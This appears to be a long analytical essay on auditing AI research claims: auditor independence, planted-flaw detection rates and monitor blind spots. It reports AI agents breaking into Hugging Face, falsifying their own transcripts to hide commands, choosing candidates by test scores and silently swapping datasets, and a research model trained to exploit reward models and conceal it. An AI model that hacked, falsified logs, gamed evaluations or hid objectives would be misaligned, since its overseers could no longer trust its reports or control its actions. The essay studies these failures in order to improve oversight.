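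Other flaws are hard to prove to a judge. If a hunter who is right has only an even chance of convincing the judge, the reward must be twice as large to attract the same people. Such odds are common in disputes about the quality of research ideas or the fairness of a hiring system. Hunters will prefer a crash, which is easy to prove, to a subtle bias that matters more. Sophos likewise warns that bounties can skew results towards less severe flaws.

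Testing a claim may also cost too much. If the test requires retraining a large model for $50,000 and has a one in ten chance of refuting the claim, the reward must exceed $500,000 for a challenger to profit on average. Even then, hardly anyone will risk $50,000 of their own money, so a bounty may go unclaimed only because nobody ran the test. The claimant would do better to pay an auditor $50,000 to run it, though an auditor paid by the claimant may hesitate to report that the claim failed.

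## Independence: who pays, who chooses and who may publish

A claimant can influence an auditor by paying for the audit or by other means, such as deciding which logs the auditor sees. Independence has at least seven parts, and one can fail while the others hold. The table shows how each failure would distort an audit of a research agent's claimed gain.

| Part | How it can fail | Effect on the findings |
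|---|---|---|
| Selection | The claimant picks the auditor | Auditors known to be lenient get the work |
| Payment | The auditor's income depends on the claimant's goodwill | Borderline results become passes |
| Access | The auditor sees the final score but not the agent's code or logs | Flaws stay hidden and the result looks clean |
| Scope | The claimant decides which weeks, tasks or models the audit covers | The findings are true but may leave out the worst part |
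| Right to publish | The claimant can cut or block the audit report | Readers see mostly the favourable audits |
| Future employment | The auditor hopes to work for the claimant | Criticism becomes milder |
| Shared blind spots | The auditor has the same tools, training or assumptions as the claimant | Both overlook the same flaw in good faith |

Selective publication can distort the findings even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a method is truly 2 points better than the baseline, and five auditors each measure the gain with an independent standard error of 2 points. A company that hires all five and publishes only the highest figure will report a gain of about 4.3 points on average. This is the winner's curse again, with auditors in place of methods. The company can avoid it by publicly naming a single auditor before the measurement.

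### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires factories with a high potential to pollute to have an outside firm measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test other arrangements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports the results, which are the strongest causal evidence on how the terms an auditor works under affect its findings.

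The team divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One group kept the old system for two years. For the other, the team changed four things:

- It assigned auditors at random, so a factory couldn't look for a lenient one and an honest auditor had no client to lose.
- A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee, meant to cover the cost of measuring properly.
- Other technicians carried out *back-checks*, returning to a random sample of factories soon after the auditor's visit to measure the same pollutants again.
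- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The new terms made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

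Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully only where the new terms applied. They evidently already knew how to measure emissions. The Gujarat evidence is therefore useful for understanding auditors who hide what they find, but not those who can't find the flaw.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show which one mattered most. They probably depend on each other. Suppose an auditor expects $2,000 of repeat business for passing a false claim, and back-checks expose one false report in five. A fine would have to exceed $10,000 to make lying unprofitable. Random assignment removes the repeat business, so a much smaller fine is enough unless the claimant offers a bribe. Back-checks are still needed, because random assignment alone gives an auditor no reason to do careful work.

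The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that could punish factories. A funder of research agents has a similar power if it can withhold the next grant. It could choose auditors at random, pay them from its own budget and have someone else repeat a fifth of their measurements. This would work well for the speed of a kernel, which a second person can time in minutes, but much less well for a claim that a chatbot stays safe through six months of further training.

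### When the client can choose another auditor

Credit rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, once earned their money by selling ratings to investors. In 1970 Moody's began to charge the companies that issue the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers. After Standard & Poor's switched too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise came in bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, where the temptation to please the issuer would be greatest.

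More competition seems to have made credit ratings worse. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch. As Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting defaults. The study was observational, so other changes in the market may have contributed.

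In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl applies this history to a current proposal for governments to set AI safety standards and license private organisations to check whether developers meet them. A developer that opts in and passes would gain partial protection from lawsuits. The nonprofit Fathom supports one version, and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar one in 2023. Scholl expects developers to choose whichever auditor is fastest and cheapest, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 crash. If an analyst at one agency refused to rate a package of loans AAA, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency.

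Supporters reply that the government can withdraw the licence of an auditor whose clients fail to meet the standards. They also expect auditors to compete by inventing better tests. In Hadfield and Clark's version, the private auditor can penalise a developer without dropping it as a client. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, adds that licensed auditors would keep technical findings apart from political decisions.

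Scholl doubts that the threat of losing a licence would be strong enough. Penalties for the rating agencies came years late and never threatened their survival, and the accountants of FTX, the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of only $745,000. He considers assigning auditors at random but objects that this would remove the competition meant to improve the tests.

Auditors who are assigned at random can still compete for a larger share of the assignments, with the share depending on how well they do in back-checks. Gujarat's bonus for accuracy worked in a similar way. A harder problem is getting the known answer that a back-check needs soon after the audit. If the standard concerns a rare disaster, ten years without one may mean that the auditor was good or merely lucky.

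*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common pool like Gujarat's. Each large developer would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them so that none came to depend on one company. Koivula and Tlaie also warn that assessors recruited from AI companies may still own shares in them, a conflict that a neutral fee does not remove. Unless the law requires contributions, a developer that dislikes the findings can stop paying.

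### Six days at OpenAI

METR, the best-known AI evaluator, takes no payment from the companies it assesses. They can still put pressure on it, because it needs them to grant access and to agree on what it may publish.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, work at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the visit and the findings.

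OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, from 26 June to 13 July. The terms excluded earlier incidents during training and a later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators established that about 700 agents joined the attack, but they could not assess how well OpenAI handled the affair because the terms excluded that too.

The visit was planned to last two days. After the investigators reported gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more records. The extra time let them correct at least one misreading. They had taken "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages for a stage of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

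OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private version contained more than 100. METR had the right to outline the terms and to tell readers whether important evidence was missing. It said that, apart from cuts noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

METR received no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that it depends on good relations with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. The disclosure is useful, but readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

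METR has published unwelcome findings despite the need for good relations. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. In October, according to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one from Redwood published the results of a three-week attack on OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, in which they found several new weaknesses.

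### Anthropic's research speed-up

METR's largest assessment of 2026 examined an unusual kind of claimed gain, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff reviewed internal test scores, computing records and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. On 5 November they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They attributed most of the speedup to the use of AI in research.

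Outsiders can check little of this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's account of how Anthropic removed from a report of about 100 pages most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The report still includes an estimate that scores on a combined index of benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But that estimate relies on unreleased models, and Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for a single jump with no lasting change of pace.

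METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and tell readers what kinds of evidence were missing. In its redaction statement, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, METR acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. In the Sakana case, by contrast, a sceptic could download the kernels and time them.

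Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the danger METR was warning about. This is a reasonable argument against publishing everything, but a weaker one against showing the evidence in confidence to a second team, which could test METR's interpretation without revealing the details to competitors.

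On the same day, METR published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. METR had seen the public version, a private version and other internal data. It found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Nobody could have reached that finding from the public version alone. Anthropic allowed METR to publish the finding while preparing to sell shares to the public.

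It is hard to say whether dependence on Anthropic would have raised or lowered the estimate of the speed-up, because investors may like rapid progress while regulators may find it alarming. METR also has leanings, since its purpose is to give early warning of danger. But Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the result was not simply what they were looking for. METR warned that it could be overstating the change if Anthropic had understated its earlier progress, or if the gains did not extend to messier work.

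### Who may talk to the auditor

Auditors learn a lot from employees, who know which datasets are incomplete and which experiments were quietly dropped. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely its staff could talk. The company had just dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood.

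Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied sharing any company secrets. Korbak wrote that the only reason he was given for his dismissal was the way he had communicated with METR, and that he received no details and nothing in writing. Wang said that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to it for her work and the IT department had failed to remove that access.

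OpenAI denied that it had punished anyone for raising concerns. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it blamed violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described. The company told NPR that each had violated policies more than once, and that the problem extended beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It did not publish the details, and METR declined to comment, so outsiders can't determine which account is right.

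The dismissals can affect later audits whichever account is right. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to tell an auditor as little as possible. A company could reduce that fear by telling staff in writing, before an audit begins, what they may discuss.

The agreements that followed treat staff conversations differently. On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access like that of its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data and some details of model design. Anthropic had a much broader right to redact the November assessment.

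In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

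The assessors may hold substantive conversations only with staff on an approved list and can't read OpenAI's internal chat, according to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which cites NPR. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that no industry standard exists yet. The terms fall short of the employee-like access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. An approved list especially hampers an adversarial audit, because the auditor most needs to hear from people the company would not think to suggest.

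### Rules for an audit

Developers can set such terms because evaluators have little bargaining power. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes how SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested the biology skills of OpenAI's Astra model before release. OpenAI had agreed to five business days, but SecureBio got four and narrowed its assessment as a result. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard, at least 20 are often necessary. Readers know that SecureBio narrowed the assessment because AEF-1 also calls for evaluators to disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest.

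Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. NPR found no mention of the possible conflict in either company's press releases. Arthur Andersen was in a similar position at Enron. It earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company whose accounts it audited, and it overlooked signs of fraud.

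In July 2026, Illinois passed the first US state law requiring large frontier developers to have independent audits every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. Such a law can strengthen auditors' position because developers can no longer avoid criticism by not inviting auditors. But Gujarat's factories were also legally required to hire auditors, and most violations went unreported until the way auditors were assigned and paid changed.

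Readers also need to know how thorough an audit was. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which proposed four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 roughly matches current practice, with audits of limited duration, limited outside testing and restricted access to models, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Level 4 requires continuous checking that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor, and its evidence would be strong enough to support a treaty between nations.

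The levels would help a reader compare SecureBio's four days with METR's eleven weeks. But a high level would not rule out a conflict of interest, so an audit report should state the terms of payment, selection and publication next to the level. AVERI also has interests to declare, because its funders include employees of leading AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company, which could gain from wider use of audits. METR refuses payment from employees of leading AI companies.

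### AI auditors

An AI auditor has no career to protect and can read a thousand logs overnight. At OpenAI, METR had three people to analyze about 1,300 very long transcripts, so it used AI agents for much of the work. It describes those agents as often unreliable.

Cheap AI auditors also make it easier to shop for a favourable verdict. A company that would never hire ten audit firms can run an AI auditor ten times with different instructions and publish only the most favourable result. If the company also trained the auditing model, it has more influence over the auditor than any fee could give it. An outsider should therefore choose the model and the instructions, and publish every run.

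Shared blind spots are harder to remove. Suppose a research agent rescales its data using averages that include the test rows, which leaks information about the test into training. If the agent has learned from thousands of published programs that do the same, it may fail to flag the error. A second copy of the model has learned from the same programs and will probably approve the code. The monitor in Anthropic's August study had this weakness because it ran the same model as the agents it watched.

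The loss can be large. Let m be the share of flaws that the agent overlooks, and suppose that the monitor overlooks the same share. If ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, then

share that both overlook = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If the agent and the monitor each miss 30% of flaws and their misses are uncorrelated, 9% of flaws escape both. With a correlation of 0.6, nearly 22% do. The monitor then catches only 28% of the flaws that the agent missed, although it catches 70% of flaws in general. Testing the monitor on ordinary flaws would therefore make it look much more useful than it is.

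Real models do share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Some of the excess may come from wrong options that would tempt anyone, even a human expert. But models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, which tempting options can't explain.

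Using a monitor from a different company may help less than one would hope. Kim and colleagues found that the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Agreement between two AI reviewers can therefore mislead, as it did with the fixed-size kernel that Zhang and colleagues cleared of cheating.

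An older or smaller model might make more distinctive mistakes, but it would also make more of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes tests in which one model, the monitor, had to notice whether an agent was secretly pursuing a second task. The monitor's accuracy depended on how strong it was relative to the agent. An auditor choosing between a strong monitor with familiar blind spots and a weaker one with different blind spots can test both on known flaws that the agent overlooked and count how many each catches.

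Deliberate cheating is different because a copy of the agent may recognise it in an accurate log, but the log may be false. At OpenAI, agents worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. METR found small falsifications of this kind in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A model from another company would read the same false transcript, so the auditor needs records that the agent can't write to.

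Auditors can avoid many shared errors of judgement by running a test instead of asking for an opinion. If a monitor approves the code that rescales the data, the auditor can compute the averages without the test rows and remeasure the gain. The result doesn't depend on whether either model considers the original code normal. Someone still has to think of the test, and a person or program with a different background from the agent's is more likely to.

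## Measuring what an audit misses

To find out how many flaws an auditor overlooks, someone can plant flaws in the work before the audit and count how many the auditor reports:

detection rate = planted flaws reported ÷ planted flaws present

An auditor who reports 14 of 20 flaws has a measured detection rate of 70%, but with so few flaws the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. A funder who wants separate rates for several types of flaw needs dozens of flaws of each type.

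### How to plant a flaw

The person who plants the flaws should be neither the claimant nor anyone who works with the auditors. A claimant could choose flaws that make a friendly auditor look good. Before the audit, the planter seals a list of each flaw's location and effect. The auditors should not know which jobs contain planted flaws, or they may work harder than usual on those jobs. Afterwards, somebody has to remove every planted flaw so that nobody relies on the altered work.

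*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives examples of planted errors in research papers. One changes a speedup of 2.25 times to 2.5 times in the abstract but not in the results. Another replaces a statement that the training and test data don't overlap with one that they are the same, but a later passage still describes separate data. A careful reader can catch both errors because each contradicts another part of the paper.

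A research agent's worst flaws may leave no contradictions in its report. Sakana's memory fault, for example, produced false speedups that a paper could report consistently. Someone planting a similar flaw to test an audit has to change the code, rerun the experiment and report the false gain. Rerunning the experiment without the flaw also shows whether it matters, since the gain should shrink if it does.

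Planted errors are not always valid. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) checked 40 of its planted errors by hand and judged only 33 clearly valid. The best system it tested found 71.6% of all the planted errors. If the 40 were typical and every planted error the system found was valid, it found about 87% of the valid ones.

Planted errors can also be too easy to find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) describes a first set of errors so basic that AI models found almost all of them. He made later errors harder to find, often by deleting information instead of altering it. A detection rate therefore depends partly on how hard the person planting the errors chose to make them.

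An auditor who objects to everything will find every planted flaw, so the test must also include clean copies, which have no planted flaws. Somebody has to check the objections to the clean copies, because those copies may still contain genuine errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) measured both detection and false objections when GPT-5.5 reviewed astrophysics papers. With a one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the planted errors. A longer prompt that listed the types of error to look for raised this to 68.9%, but the share of its objections to clean copies that were false also rose, from 8.7% to 17.1%.

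### Planted errors at the BMJ

The BMJ, a medical journal, has tested its reviewers in this way since the 1990s. *The Peer Review Process* recounts a 1998 experiment by Godlee, Gale and Martyn in which no reviewer found more than five of the eight errors added to a paper. But a low count does not necessarily mean a bad review. One participant later wrote to Times Higher Education that he had listed three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable and offered to look for more flaws if the editors wanted.

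A larger trial involved 607 reviewers and three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* that reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30% of the major errors. Reviewers most often noticed a biased method of assigning participants to groups. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection found it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

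In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned reviewers to a one-day workshop, a self-taught course or no training. On the next paper, the self-taught group found an average of 3.14 major errors, the workshop group 2.96 and the untrained group 2.13. Training therefore helped reviewers find about one more of the nine errors. About six months later, the trained groups still found slightly more errors, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, concludes from a wider set of studies that training may slightly improve error detection.

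The reviewers were unpaid and knew that the papers were part of a study. Schroter and colleagues point out that this could have made them more or less careful, and that some may have stopped once they had found enough errors to reject the paper. Reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed, so the averages for later papers probably overstate how many errors reviewers in general would find.

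Planting nine errors also makes a reviewer's overall verdict look more reliable than it would be on a paper with one. A reviewer with an independent 29% chance of finding each error would miss all nine about 5% of the time, but would miss a single error 71% of the time. Even with nine errors to find, about a quarter of the untrained reviewers did not recommend rejecting the second paper.

### A model with a hidden objective

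*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic tested auditors on an AI model with a concealed defect. One group at the company altered a Claude model to do whatever it had learned that *reward models*, which score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters, would score highly, even when users would not like it.

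The group trained the model on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. It then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of these errors and found that the model exploited the other five as well. Further training made the model unlikely to admit any of this.

Four teams who knew nothing about the defect investigated for up to about two days. To succeed, a team had to explain the cause of the model's odd behaviour and identify more than 90% of the 52 errors. Three teams received the training data, in which one text in 10,000 was an invented document. Two of those teams could also use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret.

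| Team | Access | Outcome | Working hours, all members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's internals, training data, autoencoders | Found the cause | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model's internals, training data, autoencoders | Found the cause | 31 |
| 3 | Model's internals (not used), training data | Found the cause | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Failed | More than 70 |

The hours for the successful teams count the time until they discovered the invented documents. Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. The model listed all 52 errors when someone asked about the fictional Oxford study that had supposedly discovered them, so Team 4 could in principle have succeeded, but nobody on the team knew to ask about the study.

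The result suggests that access to training data helps a great deal, although team 4 also differed from the others in coming from outside Anthropic. The success rate of three out of four is also inflated. The organisers had planned a single team with autoencoders, but one member found the documents in 90 minutes, before most colleagues in California were awake, and the organisers then made that person a separate team. Under the original plan, two teams out of three would have succeeded.

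The way the group planted the defect also left clues. Team 3 first found an invented document by searching for "Carlos Mendoza", a name that the model writing the documents tended to reuse. Marks and colleagues believe the team would have found the documents anyway, because it was about to search for "reward model". A defect that arose by accident might have no documents describing it.

### Many defects instead of one

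Estimating a detection rate requires more than one defect. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times and submitted ten guesses per attempt. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right, so nine false alarms did not lower the agent's score.

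The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model under investigation. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. With that tool, a second AI model writes the openings of many different texts, and the investigated model continues them.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the team had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing their behaviour. It succeeded in 22.2% of attempts on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had been trained more strongly not to confess. Anthropic's 2025 game also used documents describing the behaviour, so it may have been an easier test than a naturally occurring defect would be.

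Zubeldia and colleagues provide some of the most detailed recent figures for research papers. They planted 357 errors in 30 papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning, and compared twelve AI reviewers. One was their own system, Skepthical, which must run code to check numbers and read the cited papers to check citations. The table gives detection rates, in percent, on the astrophysics papers for three systems given the same detailed instructions.

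| Type of error | Skepthical | GPT-5.5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misused citations | 46.7 | 18.2 | 26.7 |
| Wrong numbers | 80.0 | 79.5 | 91.1 |
| Wrong mathematics | 73.8 | 75.6 | 71.4 |
| Contradictions and other general faults | 82.2 | 72.7 | 55.6 |
| All errors | 70.6 | 61.3 | 61.0 |

An average of 61% would badly mislead someone using Claude Code to check citations. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did, while Skepthical had no way to download them. On machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 scored highest overall, at 81.1%, probably in part because its training covered more of that literature. Newer models are now available and may do better.

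Other tests give much lower rates. In *ProReviewer* (2026), each of 115 papers contained one planted error in its findings, results or conclusions, and the best system reported only 27% of the errors. The system had recorded some of the missed errors in its working log but left them out of the review. *FLAWS* (2025) planted errors that undermined a paper's main claims, and GPT-5 located 39.1% of them with ten guesses per paper. Because the errors, models and scoring rules all differ, a funder can infer little from one test's rate about how well an auditor would find another kind of flaw.

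### The paper alone, or the logs as well

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied flaws typical of AI systems that carry out a whole research project and write the paper. They tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on an invented puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes, so neither could rely on remembered answers. A separate experiment isolated each of four failures:

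- *Choosing easy benchmarks.* The systems had to pick four datasets from 20 whose difficulty was hidden.
- *Data leakage.* The researchers made 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong, so a score above 80% or 70% would suggest that a system had used the test data in training.
- *Misuse of metrics.* They offered two equally good measures and corrupted the test data so that one looked worse.
- *Selecting on the test result.* They swapped the test scores of five candidate projects, so that the one with the best training and validation results now had the worst test score.

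The evidence was clearest for the last failure, choosing candidates by their test scores. Before the test scores were swapped, The AI Scientist v2 never chose the candidate with the worst training and validation results. After the swap, it chose that candidate in 49% of trials, because that candidate now had the highest test score. Neither system trained on the test data, but both sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller or invented dataset without saying so in the paper. The AI Scientist v2 reported several perfect scores on these substitute datasets.

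Luo and colleagues then gave an AI auditor 200 projects for each failure, half of them with the flaw. The auditor judged each project once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code. The table shows the percentage of flawed projects it caught and of clean ones it wrongly flagged.

| Failure | Caught, paper alone | Wrongly flagged, paper alone | Caught, with logs and code | Wrongly flagged, with logs and code |
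|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 67 | 52 | 87 | 42 |
| Data leakage | 47 | 56 | 83 | 22 |
| Misuse of metrics | 42 | 44 | 76 | 29 |
| Selecting on the test result | 32 | 25 | 67 | 27 |
| Average | 47 | 44 | 78 | 30 |

With only the paper, the auditor did barely better than chance. For data leakage, the experiment's design may explain this. Leakage did not occur naturally, so the researchers planted it by editing the code and logs. If they left the paper unchanged, nobody could have found the flaw by reading it. But access to the code and logs also helped the auditor detect selection on the test result, which the systems did without prompting.

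The auditor would still raise too many false alarms for routine use. If 100 of 1,000 projects had a flaw, it would catch 78 of them but also flag 270 of the 900 clean projects, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be correct.

People may benefit from the full record even more, because they rarely have time to read it. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves every step, along with an AI agent that answers questions about the record. The team planted errors in the system's research and asked people to review it. The share of reported problems that matched a planted error was nine times as high for reviewers who could use the agent as for those who had only the paper and code. The same team built the system and the test, so an independent replication would be valuable.

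### Estimating the flaws nobody found

Two teams that work separately can estimate how many real flaws both have missed, without planting any. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose team A finds 12 flaws, team B finds 10, and six are the same. Team B found half of the flaws that team A found. If team B also found half of all the flaws, its 10 must be half of the total, which is therefore 20:

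estimated total = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

The teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so about four of the estimated 20 remain. Because the counts are small, the estimated total has a standard error of about three, and the teams may have found nearly everything or missed twice as many flaws as estimated.

The calculation assumes that team B is no more likely to find a flaw that team A found than one that team A missed. Teams with similar training and tools usually break this assumption, because the same flaws are easy for both. Suppose there are 15 easy flaws that each team finds 80% of the time and 15 hard ones that each finds 10% of the time. On average, each team finds 13.5 flaws and they share about 9.8, which gives an estimated total of about 19. The teams would conclude that one or two flaws remain unfound, when the true number is about 13.

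The results of Zubeldia and colleagues can test the formula because the true total is known. Of the 177 errors in the astrophysics papers, Skepthical found 125 and Claude Code found 108. The published correlation between their results implies that both found about 87 of them. The formula gives a total of 155 errors, which would mean that both missed nine, but both actually missed 31.

The method works much better on citation errors. Skepthical found 21 of the 45, Claude Code found 12, and both found about six of the same ones, which gives an estimated total of 42. One system read the cited papers and the other did not, so errors that were easy for one to find were not especially easy for the other. Two teams hired to estimate how many errors an audit misses should therefore work differently and not share findings.

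With more than two auditors, one can count the flaws that only one of them found. If most flaws have a single finder, there are probably many others with none. If nearly every flaw has several finders, few of that kind are likely to remain. For m auditors of similar skill, a common estimate is

flaws nobody found ≈ ((m − 1) ÷ m) × f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

where f₁ is the number of flaws with exactly one finder and f₂ the number with exactly two. If ten auditors report 12 flaws with one finder and six with two, about 11 remain. For the two teams above, f₁ is 10 and f₂ is 6, which gives about four, as before. The estimate is best read as a minimum, because some flaws are harder to find than others. A bounty programme can use this method only if it records duplicate reports, including those it doesn't pay for.

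Neither method can count flaws that no auditor can see. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to eleven AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 71, and together they found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, he had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. If every auditor checks only what is on the page, the overlap between their findings can't be used to estimate how many omissions they missed.

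### Flaws the planter didn't think of

Planted flaws have a related weakness, because they include only flaws that somebody imagined. In Anthropic's April 2026 study, for example, agents found shortcuts on maths and coding that the researchers had not predicted and so could not have planted beforehand. A high detection rate on the flaws they had predicted would have given no assurance about those shortcuts.

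Even when the planter has thought of every type of flaw, the measured catch rate depends on the mix. Suppose an auditor catches 90% of weak baselines and 20% of data leaks. A test with equal numbers of each gives a catch rate of 55%. But if a research agent produces nine leaks for every weak baseline, the auditor will catch only 27% of its flaws. Nobody knows the true mix for a new agent. Litvak raises the same problem for psychology papers and considers estimating the mix from what reviewers find, corrected for how often they miss each type. He concludes that this fails when there is a type they never catch.

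Planters can widen the range of flaws they plant by copying some from real incidents and asking people who have never met the auditors to invent others. They can also have a research agent search for ways to exploit a deliberately weak scorer, then test whether auditors catch the exploits it finds. This produces flaws that no person designed, though a different agent may find different ones.

Flaws that nobody planted provide a useful check on an audit. The auditing agent that Queen and colleagues built found one when it caught their research system using test data while developing a model. When an unexpected exploit is discovered, auditors can also return to earlier work that contained it and count how often they approved that work. This measures their performance on natural flaws, but only on those that somebody eventually noticed.

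## What a failed attempt to break a gain shows

When auditors fail to break a claimed gain, their failure supports the gain only if they would probably have succeeded had it been false. Philosophers and statisticians have long disagreed about how much support a passed test gives, and the disagreement affects what auditors should record when their attack fails.

### Severe tests

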